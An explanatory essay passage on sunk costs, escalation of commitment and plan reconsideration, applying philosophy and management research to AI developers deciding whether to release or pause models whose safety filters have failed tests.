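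A manager who has already lost $80 million may feel the loss of another $20 million less. But the people an unsafe model might harm did not lose the $80 million, so the harm would be no smaller for them.

### Kelly on redeeming past effort

The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004), argues that it can be rational to act for the sake of past effort. This challenges the second premise of the standard argument. Later actions can't change the size of a past sacrifice, but they may affect whether it was in vain. According to Crooked Timber's *Sunk Costs* (2004), the main idea is that later events partly determine the value of an earlier action, so a present action can be worth taking because it redeems a past one.

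Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes one of Kelly's examples, in which other people have made great sacrifices for something valuable. A person might prefer that those sacrifices not be in vain, which Kelly describes as a desire that they help to bring about the good for which people made them. That desire gives the person a reason to finish the work, and a newcomer to the project would lack that reason.

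*Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion. It accepts the textbook rule that caring about sunk costs is irrational, but argues that a past investment is not sunk while a person can still change its significance. On both views, past effort can be a reason to continue, but neither gives a way to measure how strong that reason is.

Suppose engineers have worked for two years on a model to help hospitals keep hackers out. Then tests show that its filter lets hackers use the model too. Liu (2024), in *Prudential Redemption and Its Significance*, argues that a later event does not redeem an earlier one merely because the two are causally linked. Releasing the model would be a result of the engineers' work, but it would not redeem that work, because it could cause the break-ins they were trying to prevent.

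Once a safety premise has proved false, Kelly's argument supports pausing to repair the filter much more than it supports carrying on, because the repair could still make the two years of work worthwhile. If the filter is merely unproven, a release might also make the work worthwhile, so the argument still gives some support for releasing. But the engineers' wish to see their work matter then has to be weighed against the safety of people who would bear the risk and had no part in the project.

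### Doody on hiding a bad result

Ryan Doody begins *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy* by comparing two people who have spent money they can't get back. One has bought a $100 opera ticket and no longer wants to go, but still feels some pressure to use it. The other is a camper who has rented an expensive raincoat and feels no pressure to wear it in bright sunshine. Doody's explanation is that going to the opera can hide the fact that the purchase turned out badly, because nobody else knows how the ticket holder feels, while wearing a raincoat in the sun only draws attention to it.

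Doody calls what people want to hide "diachronic misfortune". A person suffers it when a series of choices leads to a result that is worse, by their own standards, than other choices would have produced. This can happen to someone who reasoned perfectly and was unlucky. But people judge one another by results and prefer partners who succeed. Doody argues that humans have therefore come to want a flattering and plausible story about their choices for its own sake, much as they want sweet food. If a person has that desire and nothing outweighs it, acting on it need not be irrational.

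An obvious objection is that such a person cares about the story, not the sunk cost. Doody illustrates this with an opera ticket that would explode if its owner stayed at home. The owner would have an excellent reason to go, but that would not show that honouring sunk costs is rational. Doody replies that the connection in his own case is much tighter, because the spending itself makes staying at home look like a mistake. Following Kelly, he adds that honouring sunk costs may be irrational if it means being moved by the bare fact of past spending, but that hardly anyone does this.

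Doody defends the opera-goer well, but his defence does not undermine the standard argument, because a flattering story is a future benefit that only one option offers. He also grants that the textbooks are right about anyone whose main aim is to make money.

A manager might release a model so that nobody finds out the filter has failed. Doody's account explains this temptation, but customers and outsiders can't protect themselves from a failure they don't know about, so hiding it makes the harm worse. Doody also expects the temptation to disappear once everyone knows that a choice turned out badly. For example, OpenAI could not have hidden the failure of its sandboxes by continuing training after the Hugging Face break-in became public. The temptation is greatest while a safety failure is still secret, when only the company's own staff can act on it.

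### Information, reputation and limited funds

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that letting past spending affect a decision is rational in a broad range of situations. They give three reasons: the information the spending provides, its effect on reputation, and limits on money and time.

Baliga and Ely suggest that a person who has forgotten some of the reasons for starting a project can treat a large past investment as a sign that the reasons were good. The same inference is sensible, up to a point, in a company where staff have left and few records remain. But if the people who approved the $80 million believed that the filter worked, their approval is no evidence against a later test that the filter failed, because they decided before anyone had the result.

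A company that usually finishes what it starts may find it easier to attract partners and staff, which is a future benefit. That benefit can remain after a safety premise fails, but releasing a model with a known fault would damage the developer's reputation for safety. The manager in charge also has a reputation separate from the company's. *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect* (1989) attributes persistence to the higher wages that managers with a reputation for talent can expect. A manager may therefore gain by continuing a project that the company would do better to drop.

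Limited money and time restrict the alternatives. A company that has used most of its computing budget may be unable to train a safer model this year, leaving it to choose between finishing the current one and having none. It still faces that choice after a safety premise fails, but the lack of alternatives does not make the unsafe model safer. A shortage of money can also be a reason to stop, since the company may be unable to compensate the victims of an accident.

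All three grounds are compatible with the standard argument, because in each case the past spending either is evidence about the future or has changed what the company can do next.

### Reusable assets, cancellation fees and a low cost to finish

Managers who say that a company has "too much invested to stop" may be referring to an asset the company still has, such as a trained base model, rather than to a sunk cost. The money spent on the model is gone, but the company may be able to use the model in another product or license it to someone else. OpenAI kept the base model when it dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

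Reusable assets often make stopping more attractive. Suppose the company can stop its run after spending $80 million and use the partly trained model in another product, where it would be worth $25 million. Finishing would still cost another $20 million and bring in $30 million, a gain of $10 million, but the company would give up the $25 million. It should therefore stop, though it should finish if the model had no second use. If the company could finish the run and still use the model in the other product, it would get the $25 million either way, so that amount wouldn't affect the decision.

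The value of a base model depends on which premise failed. If a filter is broken, the model is still as useful as before in a product with a better filter, but a fault in the model may affect every product built on it.

A cancellation fee is also a reason to continue, because the company can still avoid it. If a data centre charges $5 million for ending a contract early, stopping costs $5 million more than it otherwise would. A non-refundable deposit is not a reason to continue, because the company has already paid it. Rent that the company owes for the rest of the year, whether or not it uses the computers, is not a reason either. The rent is not strictly a sunk cost, because the company has not paid it yet, but the company owes the same amount whether it continues or stops.

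The last case is a low remaining cost. *Dollars, Sense, and Sunk Costs* (Northcraft and Wolf, 1984) shows how past spending changes the expected rate of return on the money still to be spent. At the start, the company expected to turn $100 million into $110 million, a return of 10 per cent. With $80 million gone, the last $20 million would bring in the same $110 million, a return of 450 per cent, ignoring the time it takes. Even after the model's value has dropped to $30 million, the return on the last $20 million is 50 per cent. Bad news that would have ruled out the project at the start may therefore not justify stopping it near the end.

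This is the best argument for finishing an expensive run, but it depends on an honest estimate of the remaining cost. A run that has used 80 per cent of its budget is less than 80 per cent complete if the company has learned that its safeguards do not work. The original $20 million did not include the cost of repairing and retesting them, because the company had assumed that they worked.

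## Why organisations persist with failing projects

The people who estimate the cost of finishing a training run are often the ones who proposed it, and they may not want to hear that it is failing. Psychologists and management researchers have studied people in this position since the 1970s. When someone continues or increases investment in a course of action despite evidence that it is failing, these researchers call it escalation of commitment.

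Escalation is a pattern of behaviour, and the sunk cost effect is one possible cause of it. Past spending can influence people even when nothing has gone wrong, as it seems to have influenced the theatre-goers who had paid full price. People can also escalate after spending very little. A manager who has told the board that a filter will work may defend it against bad test results simply because she doesn't want to take back what she said.

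For persistence to count as escalation, the evidence of failure must also have reached the people in charge. OpenAI's training in the week after the Hugging Face break-in was not escalation, because nobody at the company knew about the break-in yet.

### Staw's experiment

The research began with *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), which asked 240 business students to play the role of an executive at a company whose income was falling. The company had $10 million to spend on developing either its consumer or its industrial products. Some students chose between the two divisions themselves, and others read that somebody else had already chosen.

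The students then saw results for the next five years. In one version, the chosen division had recovered while the other kept losing money, and in the second version the results were reversed. Finally, each student split another $20 million between the two divisions.

In one experiment, students who had chosen a failing division themselves gave it far more money than students who had inherited the choice. The usual explanation is self-justification. According to *Vicarious Entrapment*, a paper on people who increase their commitment to decisions they took over from someone else, failure threatens people's good opinion of themselves, so they invest more in the hope of proving that they were right.

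Some of the generosity towards the failing division may have been reasonable, since a student could think the weaker division needed research money more. That wouldn't explain why it mattered who had made the first choice. But students who chose a division presumably thought it was the better prospect, whereas some who inherited the choice would have picked the other one, so part of the gap may reflect an honest difference of opinion about the divisions.

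The students had to give the $20 million to one division or the other, so the exercise measured how people divide new money between two projects. A developer deciding whether to pause a training run can choose to stop, which the students could not do.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Later researchers have had trouble reproducing Staw's finding. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, translated his materials into Polish and analysed the answers of 365 people, about 50 per cent more than in the original study. Participants gave more money to divisions that were doing well, and having made the first choice themselves had no detectable effect on how much they gave. The study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fairly small effect, of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

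Staw had asked the students who chose for themselves to write a short justification of their choice. Białek and colleagues left this step out because writing a justification also helps people remember the information, which could confound the results. But if people escalate to justify themselves, defending the choice in writing may be what commits them to it. The study is therefore good evidence that responsibility alone is not enough to make people escalate, but weaker evidence about an executive who has defended a plan to the board.

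Other studies have also given mixed results. *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm* (Singer and Singer, 1986) repeated only the condition in which people had chosen a division that then failed, and found no escalation. Some participants cut the failed division's funding. Those who tend to shut out upsetting information, and those who believe they control what happens to them, divided the money about equally. Białek and colleagues mention earlier studies that found escalation in simulated management decisions but not in marketing, and among German participants but not Chinese ones.

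Escalation of commitment may occur only under particular conditions. Martens and Orzen (2021) used the standard methods of experimental economics in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*. Their participants responded differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and when they had made the first investment themselves. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which followed a plan set before data collection, reports partial support for Staw.

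Being responsible for a failing choice probably makes some people invest more in some circumstances, but it won't necessarily affect a given manager. There is also little evidence that people who invest more once keep doing so over a series of decisions, as they would have to for this effect to sustain a failing project for several years.

### The Shoreham nuclear plant

Almost all the early research on escalation concerned individuals. *Organizational Escalation and Exit* (Ross and Staw, 1993) examines how it works in an organisation, using the Long Island Lighting Company's decision to build and operate the Shoreham nuclear power plant in New York State. The first cost estimate was $75 million. The project eventually wasted billions of dollars, and the plant never entered commercial service.

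Researchers sort the causes of escalation into four groups: project, psychological, social and organisational. Project causes are features of the work itself. A half-built nuclear plant earns nothing and has little other use, so each time its owner reviews the project, finishing may look better than stopping. *A Return to the Dynamics of Escalation and Withdrawal Behavior* (Bowen and Radzicki, 1991) suggests that the costs a company would incur only by stopping may be crucial to the decision to continue. A cancellation fee, for example, is a good reason to continue. But managers act on their own estimates, which may overstate the cost of stopping or understate the cost of finishing.

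The psychological causes include self-justification and the sunk cost effect. People may also feel an urge to act after bad news. In Staw's exercise, acting meant spending money, but in a company with a release date, the same urge could lead someone to stop the release.

The social causes of persistence come from concern about other people's opinions. An executive who has promised investors a model may expect to lose their confidence by withdrawing it. But in experiments, people were as likely to commit further to a failing project in private as in public, possibly because they had already absorbed how others would judge them.

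A project becomes harder to stop for organisational reasons once it has staff, a budget and a place in other departments' plans. If an AI company cancels a model, engineers may lose their team and the sales department may have nothing to sell that quarter. Each group can have a sound reason to protect its own work even when the company as a whole would do better to stop. A company can therefore persist with a failing project without anyone in it having reasoned badly, which may be the most important difference between a company and a student in an experiment.

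A single case can't show how much each cause contributes, since a project as large as Shoreham is likely to involve all four. Researchers also tend to choose famous failures. *Cutting Your Losses*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article on stopping troubled computing projects, draws on surveys, published accounts and detailed case studies. Its sources cover the automated baggage system at Denver International Airport and Taurus, a failed system for the London Stock Exchange. Such cases help explain how organisations persist, but not how often they do so or how often persistence succeeds. To find that out, researchers would also need to study projects that looked equally bad halfway through and then succeeded.

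### When persistence is reasonable

In 1987 Michael Bowen argued that researchers were too quick to treat persistence as an error. Managers often receive ambiguous feedback, and a bad early result may not rule out eventual success. On this view, many supposed cases of escalation are reasonable decisions under uncertainty.

Suppose a team is 70 per cent confident that its design for a filter is sound. A sound design would fail an early test 60 per cent of the time, and an unsound one 90 per cent of the time. If the tests are independent, one failure lowers the team's confidence to about 61 per cent, a second to 51 per cent and a third to 41 per cent. If the work is worth paying for whenever confidence is above 45 per cent, the team should carry on after two failures and stop after the third.

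An outsider who learned that the team had continued after two failed tests might wrongly accuse it of escalation. But the team could still go on too long, because each failure reduces its confidence by only about ten points. No single result looks decisive, so the team can miss the point at which it should stop.

Hindsight makes these cases harder to judge. During the 2008 financial crisis, the US government committed $85 billion to support the insurer AIG. The commitment grew to $172 billion as new problems appeared, although government auditors were very unsure whether AIG could repay it. That looks like escalation, but AIG eventually repaid the money. The repayment doesn't show whether the government judged the risk well or was lucky.

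Bowen's argument supports further research better than it supports a release. A team that tries a third version of its filter mainly risks its own time and money. If it releases the model when it is 51 per cent confident in the design, it also puts other people at risk, so ambiguous results are then a reason to wait.

*Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023) points out that people may also abandon a successful course of action too early, and that research has mostly studied the opposite error of persisting too long. Heath's 1995 experiments on budgets are an exception. An experiment that offers people only failing projects cannot detect premature quitting, because quitting always appears to be the right choice.

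An AI developer that gives up on a filter too early may delay a useful product, but one that persists too long with a release whose filter has failed may harm people outside the company. When the plan is a commitment to hold back, giving up too early may harm them instead.

### Ways to reduce escalation

If people escalate to justify their own earlier decisions, a company could give the next decision to someone else. *Vicarious Entrapment* reports that removing personal responsibility reduces escalation, and cites Staw's experiment as part of the evidence. Since most support for the idea came from students in controlled settings, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested it in a working organisation in 1989, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*. They found conditional support for having different people make the first decision and the next, but no support for another proposal, reducing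 the risk that the project would fail.

More recent evidence is no more conclusive. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, FORRT's record of attempts to repeat Staw's study, lists a mixed outcome for a 2022 test that varied responsibility.

A new decision-maker may also persist with a project because of what others have invested in it. Białek and colleagues describe research in which people were more likely to keep eating a bland cake because someone else had put time, effort and money into it. In a company the pressure could be stronger. A manager who takes over a failing model from her boss has little personal responsibility for it, but she may still hesitate to call it a failure. She will probably also know less about the project, so she could instead stop one that only needs another month.

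Another remedy is a simple stopping rule, such as agreeing in advance to change course if the project misses a minimum target. Heath's results suggest that people do respect such limits, sometimes even when they would do better to exceed them. A company could also judge managers by how carefully they made a decision, whatever the result, so that reporting a failed test early does not count against them. This may work less well if managers learn to produce careful-looking paperwork for decisions they have already made.

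All of these measures depend on decision-makers hearing bad news, and some could make that less likely. If a manager automatically loses her project after a poor test result, she has a reason to postpone the test or play down the result. A company can reduce this risk by having a separate team run the tests and report the results directly to whoever makes the next decision.

Experiments give these remedies modest support, but some take little effort. Someone with no stake in a training run might be able to review the case for restarting it in a few days. A company can decide that such a review is worth doing without being sure that its managers over-commit to failing projects.

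### Language models as investors and advisers

A developer might instead ask a language model, which has no career to protect, whether to continue. But models could have picked up human habits from the human writing they learn from. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, ran Staw's exercise 2,000 times on o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The table shows how much of the $20 million the model gave, on average, to the division that had received the first investment.

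| Result of the first investment | The model had chosen the division | A predecessor had chosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | $4.65 million | $5.18 million |
| Good | $14.41 million | $14.19 million |

The model moved money away from failing divisions. It gave them slightly less when it had chosen them itself, which is the opposite of Staw's finding. Staw's paper is well known and the prompts kept some of its original dates, so the model may have recognised the exercise and given the expected answer. It might behave differently in an unfamiliar situation.

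Barkett and colleagues also asked the model to advise a vice-president on the second investment. When the first had gone badly, the model did not support putting more money into the same division in any of 500 runs. But it supported moving the money to the other division in only 12.6 per cent of another 500 runs, so a manager would have learned little from its objections. When the first investment had gone well, the model supported taking money away from the successful division in 85.8 per cent of runs and reinvesting there in 5.6 per cent. This is such odd financial advice that the study may have mislabelled some of its conditions.

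The researchers found a great deal of escalation in two further tests, but neither is convincing. In one, two copies of the model discussed the investment. They escalated in 99.2 per cent of cases when they were equals and in 46.2 per cent when one had the final say. The study gives the same two figures for the average share of the money that went to consumer products, with an overall average of 48.7 per cent. The two groups were almost the same size, so the overall average should be about 73 per cent, and at least one of these averages must be wrong.

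In the other test, the model played an executive who had championed a declining division for more than 20 years. He was going through a divorce, had a child's college fees to pay and owned stock options tied to the division. The model gave the division an average of 69 per cent of a $50 million budget. The test had no comparison group without these pressures, so it can't show that they caused the result. The options also gave the character a selfish reason to support the division, separate from any inability to admit a mistake.

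Studies from 2026 disagree on whether models are prone to this kind of error. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* found no sunk cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model, whatever labels, subject matter or persona the researchers used. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* tested models on a task in which people tend to stick with a goal long after a better one is available, and found that most models did not match the human pattern.

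Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, had models answer a question by searching a small collection of documents, which is closer to how a developer would use them. The researchers first gave each model a record of ten earlier steps. In one version these steps pursued a dead end, and in the other they were neutral and equally long. The researchers then checked whether the model switched to a more productive line of search.

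Eight of the nine models switched less often after the dead end, by 3.6 to 63.5 percentage points, although some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The drop for Claude Opus 5 was 15 points. Describing the earlier work in the record as the model's own rather than someone else's made no detectable difference.

This suggests that the failed work itself influenced the models, with no sign that they were protecting a reputation. If so, telling a model that another team made the original decision would do little to make its advice more independent. A developer might do better to give a fresh copy of the model the question and the test results, but not the long project record. However, the models in this experiment were looking up facts about invented people and events, so they might not make the same mistake when advising on a training run.

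### Judging whether an AI developer escalated

Laboratory findings on escalation at most give outsiders a reason to look at who made a decision and what those people had at stake. To show that a particular AI developer escalated, a critic would need evidence that the people in charge knew the plan was failing, that they continued or increased their investment in it, and that the remaining costs and benefits did not justify doing so.

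OpenAI's launch of the GPT-4o update does not clearly meet this standard, because most test results were favourable and the company withdrew the update quickly. The restart of its largest training run in August 2026 is a more plausible case, since the run was costly and OpenAI relied on its own staff's judgement that the new safeguards were good enough. But the company had spent weeks on repairs first, and a cautious newcomer with the same information might have made the same decision. OpenAI's wider pause in September and its decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra are hard to describe as escalation.

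Internal records would help more than psychology to explain why a company kept a failing plan. If its estimate of a model's value rose just after a bad safety result, with no new evidence about customers or revenue, a reviewer could reasonably suspect that someone had raised the estimate to defend the plan.

The same suspicion can apply to a commitment to hold back. A chief executive who has argued publicly for a pause may find it hard to admit that rivals have ignored it and that it no longer reduces the danger. Staw's exercise was about putting more money into a project, whereas a pause mainly uses up time, so it is less clear whether his findings apply. A reviewer would still need to ask what the next month of the pause is expected to achieve.

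## When a settled plan should be reopened

When a company asks what the next month of a pause will achieve, it reopens a question it had settled. A company that never does this will persist with failing plans, but reopening every decision daily would keep it from finishing anything. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about when a person should reconsider a plan, and some of their answers also apply to companies.

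### Why plans should resist reconsideration

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman treats intentions as parts of larger plans that organise what people do over time and with one another. People need such plans because thinking takes time, so it helps to settle some questions before the moment to act. They also need them to coordinate with others and with their own later activities.

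In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman gives the example of planning to fly home on Sunday evening. Once he has settled on the flight, he has to work out how to reach the airport, and he can rule out an afternoon limousine because he is meeting an old friend then. He chooses between a cab and a bus without rethinking the weekend. A release date guides a company's planning in the same way. Engineers know what to finish first, and managers know not to promise the same staff to another project. The company loses both benefits if it keeps asking whether to release the model at all.

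Donald Davidson, another philosopher, compared an intention to an interim report on what seems best given what the person now believes. On that view, the person has no reason to keep an intention once the beliefs behind it change. Bratman thinks this overlooks the work of reopening a plan, because the person has to work out the alternatives in detail and may have to rearrange everything that depended on the original choice.

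A person who learns something that makes them believe they cannot carry out a plan has to reconsider it, because nobody can rationally intend to do what they believe they cannot do. Other news, such as an extra reason in favour of the plan, normally gives no cause to reopen it. The difficult cases lie in between. For example, someone who has chosen a play over a piano concert may find that the theatre tickets cost more than they expected, or hear on the way about a string quartet performance. They can still see the play, but they might have chosen differently had they known.

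Whether a company should reconsider a settled plan depends on how much it would gain. Suppose reconsidering a release date would cost $50,000 in staff time. If the company then found that a later date would bring in $30,000 more, it would change the date and still lose $20,000 overall. If the later date would bring in $500,000 more, reconsidering would be well worth the cost.

The company usually can't know which case it is in until it has reconsidered the plan. Bratman therefore judges habits of reconsidering by how well they serve what a person rationally wants in the long run. If a good habit leads someone to leave a reasonable plan alone, it is reasonable to carry the plan out, even if reopening it would have led to a better result this time. The long-run benefits include reliability. People are more willing to arrange lunch with a friend who rarely changes his mind, and an author can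 accept early sacrifices for a book if she expects to finish it.

This resembles a theory in ethics that J. J. C. Smart attacked as "rule-worship" because it tells people to follow a useful rule even when they can see that breaking it would do more good. Bratman avoids the objection by limiting what habits decide. If it is obvious that reopening the plan would be worthwhile, and the person has no special reason to distrust that judgement, they should reopen it.

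In the example of the company with a release two weeks away, the company must reconsider its plan if the filter fails a fair test, because it can no longer release the model behind a working filter on time without a repair. If it learns only that the original test leaked, the filter may still work, so the company's usual way of handling leaked tests matters more. If it never investigates them, it will save a few days on most launches, but sooner or later it may release a dangerous model with no effective protection. The company must also count harm to outsiders when it judges this habit, because Bratman's test is based only on what the planner wants.

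Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, adds that an earlier decision keeps some weight even after someone reopens it. Anyone who wants to change the decision has the burden of proof, unless they distrust how they first reached it. A leaked test is a reason for that distrust, so a manager can't respond to the leak by saying that the company has already decided.

Bratman leaves open whether his arguments extend to the shared policies of an institution. His point about coordination probably extends, since many people arrange their work around a company's plans. His reliance on habit is less suited to a company. A person who kept deliberating about whether to deliberate would get stuck, but a company can assign one employee to decide which news warrants a meeting about the plan.

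### New reasons to ship as the date nears

People also reopen plans because they have started to want something else. The philosopher Richard Holton, in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, calls an intention a resolution if it is partly meant to hold firm against desires the person expects to have later. Someone who resolves to work this evening knows other things will look more attractive by then. On Holton's account, people show weakness of will when they unreasonably revise a resolution because of the desires it was meant to defeat.

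It is sometimes reasonable to revise a resolution. Holton imagines someone who resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like. If the thirst is far worse than he expected, he would be stubborn to carry on. It is also not weakness of will to drop a resolution after becoming convinced that its premise is false, even if the conviction is unreasonable, unless the conviction is a rationalisation produced by the desire the resolution was meant to resist.

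That exception matters for a launch team. Suppose that six weeks before the release, the team expects growing pressure to launch, so it resolves not to ship unless the filter blocks at least 95 per cent of 1,000 disguised attack requests. Two days before the release, the filter blocks 910, or 91 per cent. Team members then point out that customers are waiting, that a rival may launch first, and that some of the test requests look harmless.

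When the team made the rule, it knew customers would be impatient and rivals would be at work, so neither justifies changing it. The harmless requests in the test are a better reason, because the rule assumed the test contained only attacks. But the team might never have looked for them if the filter had scored 96 per cent.

The result depends on which requests the team checks. Suppose it examines only the 90 requests the filter let through and finds that 50 were harmless. Without those, the filter has blocked 910 of 950, or 95.8 per cent, and the model can ship. But if the team also examines the 910 blocked requests and finds that 200 were harmless, the filter has stopped 710 of 750 real attacks, or 94.7 per cent, which is just below the threshold. A team that stops checking when it gets the answer it wants can break its resolution while believing it has only corrected an error.

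Holton distinguishes between reconsidering a resolution and revising it. A resolution gives a person a strong reason not to reconsider it when the urge to do so comes from the desires it was meant to defeat. Once they reconsider, the resolution is only one consideration among many and may well be outweighed. The launch team should therefore avoid holding a meeting about whether 91 per cent is good enough, because the rule would lose most of its force once the question was open for discussion.

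Liberman (2016) objects in *Reconsidering Resolutions* that an intention not to reconsider is just as open to temptation as the resolution it protects. In a company, the manager who wants to ship may also be the one who calls the meeting to reconsider the plan. The company may then need some other way to bind itself in advance.

"We don't release models that fail the filter test" could be a description of past launches or a resolve about the next one, and staff should know which the company means. Holton (2017), in *We don't torture*, notes that George W. Bush and Barack Obama both used the sentence in the title, Bush as a statement of fact and Obama as a resolve. Holton argues that moral resolutions work against the rationalisations that temptation encourages.

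A commitment to proceed can also be a resolution, as when a team resolves to launch on time despite last-minute jitters. But a failed safety test is evidence about the model, and the resolution gives no reason to ignore it. A developer that has committed to holding back may hear that rivals have stopped being careful. The report may be true, and it may undermine a real premise of the commitment. But a developer that is tired of waiting would like to believe it, so it should check the report as strictly as it would check a report that rivals had become more careful.

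### The toxin puzzle

The launch team's rule still has a purpose when the team is tempted to break it, because a faulty filter can still do harm. By contrast, in 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a plan that serves its purpose before anyone has to carry it out. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, they intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that would make them ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If a reliable brain scanner detects the intention, the money arrives in the morning, and the person keeps it whether or not they drink.

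By the afternoon, drinking the toxin can only make a person ill. But anyone who foresees this at midnight will have trouble forming the intention to drink it, and so will miss the million dollars. The puzzle rests on a principle of Bratman's, which Holton (2009) states simply in *Strength of Will*: people should not form an intention that they already believe they ought to revise when the time comes to act.

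David Gauthier argues that drinking the toxin can be rational. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994) starts from the aim that one's life should go as well as possible. It concludes that it is rational to make a commitment and stick to it if the person expects that acting on it will leave them better off than if they had made no commitment (quoted in Mintoff, 2022, *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*).

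If a day's illness is as bad as losing $10,000, someone who forms the intention and drinks ends up $990,000 ahead of someone who never formed it. Taking the money and pouring the toxin away would be better still, but the scanner would detect anyone likely to do that, so they would get nothing.

Edward McClennen defends a similar policy, which he calls resolute choice. He sees the puzzle as a coordination problem between the person tonight and the same person tomorrow. He also argues that Bratman's own theory supports drinking. If people should judge habits by their long-run results, a habit of carrying out such plans looks excellent, because it wins a million dollars.

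Bratman replies that by the afternoon drinking would obviously achieve nothing, and that under his theory people should reconsider in obvious cases. He later added that it can be rational to keep a plan against one's present preference if one would later be glad to have kept it and would regret having dropped it. His example is a person who limits themselves to one glass of wine at dinner so that they can work later in the evening. At the table a second glass seems better, but they know they would regret it. The toxin plan fails this test because the drinker already has the money and would hardly be glad to have spent the day ill.

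Holton doubts that regret can settle every case. He describes Yuri, who loves both Tonia and Lara and vows lasting commitment to whichever of them he is with. Yuri would clearly be rational to settle on one. But he may be a contented man who would regret neither choice, or a discontented one who would regret both. The same problem could arise in a company whose managers defend whatever they did last year, so asking them what they expect to regret would help little.

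A commitment to hold back can have the same structure as the toxin puzzle. Suppose two developers agree to pause for a month each, one after the other. When the second developer's turn comes, it has already benefited from the first developer's pause and would only lose time by pausing itself. If the first developer foresees this, it will not pause either. Holton discusses deals of this kind and suggests that people should develop a tendency, recognisable to others, not to reconsider their side of an agreement. He allows exceptions if something far more important comes up or if keeping the agreement turns out to be wrong.

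### What resolute choice takes for granted

Someone who drinks the toxin learns nothing new between midnight and the afternoon. The money arrived on time, and the illness is as bad as they expected. According to Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, Bratman includes this condition in his statement of the view he calls Resolution, which applies only if there is "no unanticipated information". Resolution therefore requires people to resist a change of preference that they expected, but not to ignore a discovery.

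Under Gauthier's condition, whether a discovery undermines a commitment depends on how much worse it makes the outcome. If a doctor calls to say that the person has a rare allergy and the toxin would kill them, drinking would leave them far worse off than if they had never made the commitment, so the condition no longer supports drinking. A smaller surprise might make no difference. If the illness would last three days and be as bad as losing $30,000, the drinker would still come out $970,000 ahead.

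A developer can apply the same comparison to a promise. Suppose a company wins a $5 million contract by promising to release a model by a set date, then learns that the model's filter does not work. If the repair costs $1 million, the company is still better off than if it had never made the promise, so it should repair the filter and release the model on time. If the filter cannot be repaired in time and a release would do $20 million of harm, keeping the promise leaves things worse than never having made it.

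Gauthier's condition concerns how well things go for the person who made the commitment. A company that doesn't count harm to outsiders could therefore use the condition to justify a promise that hurts them.

### Agents that reconsider rarely or often

Computer scientists have run simple programs in simulated worlds to test how often it is worth reconsidering a plan. The work grew out of a design for artificial planners by Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), who point out that the longer deliberation takes, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine the assumptions behind it.

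Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, compared bold agents, which reconsidered only after finishing a plan, with cautious ones, which reconsidered at every opportunity. They tested the agents in a simplified version of Tileworld, a grid on which an agent pushes tiles into holes for points and avoids obstacles. Holes and other objects appear and vanish at a rate the researcher sets. How well an agent did depended on how often it reconsidered, how fast the world changed, how much information it had, and how reliably its actions worked.

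Planning time matters because the world keeps changing while an agent deliberates. Suppose a hole is ten moves away and will last for 20 ticks, and each move takes one tick. A bold agent, which doesn't reconsider on the way, arrives after ten ticks. If reconsidering takes two ticks, a cautious agent that reconsiders before every move needs 30 ticks and arrives too late. If reconsidering took no time, the cautious agent would arrive as soon as the bold one, and it could also turn back at once if the hole vanished early.

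In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Martha Pollack repeated the experiment in a more complex Tileworld, where agents also had to refuel and earned extra points for matching tiles to holes by shape. She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change. She ran 51 trials of each combination, and each trial lasted 80,000 ticks.

More committed agents generally did better, though the difference was not enormous. It was statistically significant except at the slowest rates of change, when agents had time for almost everything, and the fastest, when they failed at nearly every task. Between those extremes, the advantage of commitment grew as the world changed faster, then shrank. Faster change meant that agents lost more by stopping to deliberate, but also that each missed opportunity mattered more. Past a certain point, more commitment did not improve an agent's results.

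Pollack's results suggest that constant review can be a mistake even in a fast-changing field, because faster change also leaves less time for reviewing. An AI developer that reopened its plans after every rival's announcement could spend much of the year reviewing them. The design Pollack tested also had an override that let an agent consider a conflicting option if it looked important enough. A developer could similarly ignore most news and make an exception for evidence against a safety premise. But nobody has measured where AI development lies on Pollack's curve, so the experiment doesn't show whether a company should review its plans weekly or monthly.

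A developer differs from a Tileworld agent in other ways too. An agent that misses a hole loses points, whereas a faulty release can harm people who had no say in it. Pollack averaged the results of many trials, but a developer may not get a second chance after a serious accident. A developer also has a sales department that hopes for a particular result, a pressure the agent doesn't face.

In the experiment, Pollack's committed agents mostly ignored new options that conflicted with their current goals. A leaked filter test is instead a possible fault in the current plan, so her results give more support for ignoring a rival's new product than for ignoring the leak.

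### Four questions before reopening a plan

A developer should reopen a settled plan if there is new evidence that bears on one of the plan's premises and could change the decision, and if there is time to reconsider. Reopening the plan only means thinking it through again, and the developer may well decide to keep it.

Evidence is new if the company did not take it into account when it settled the plan. A test result that supports a familiar worry can therefore be new evidence, even though repeating the worry more loudly is not. A written record of the original decision makes it much easier to check what the company took into account.

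New evidence may concern something the plan never relied on, such as the size of the crowd at a launch event. Even evidence about a premise may not change the choice. If the model turns out to be too weak to help an attacker, the company would release it whether or not the filter works, so it doesn't need to investigate the leaked test before the launch. When the company is unsure what an investigation would find, it can ask what it would do in the worst plausible case. It would calculate separately how much to spend on investigating.

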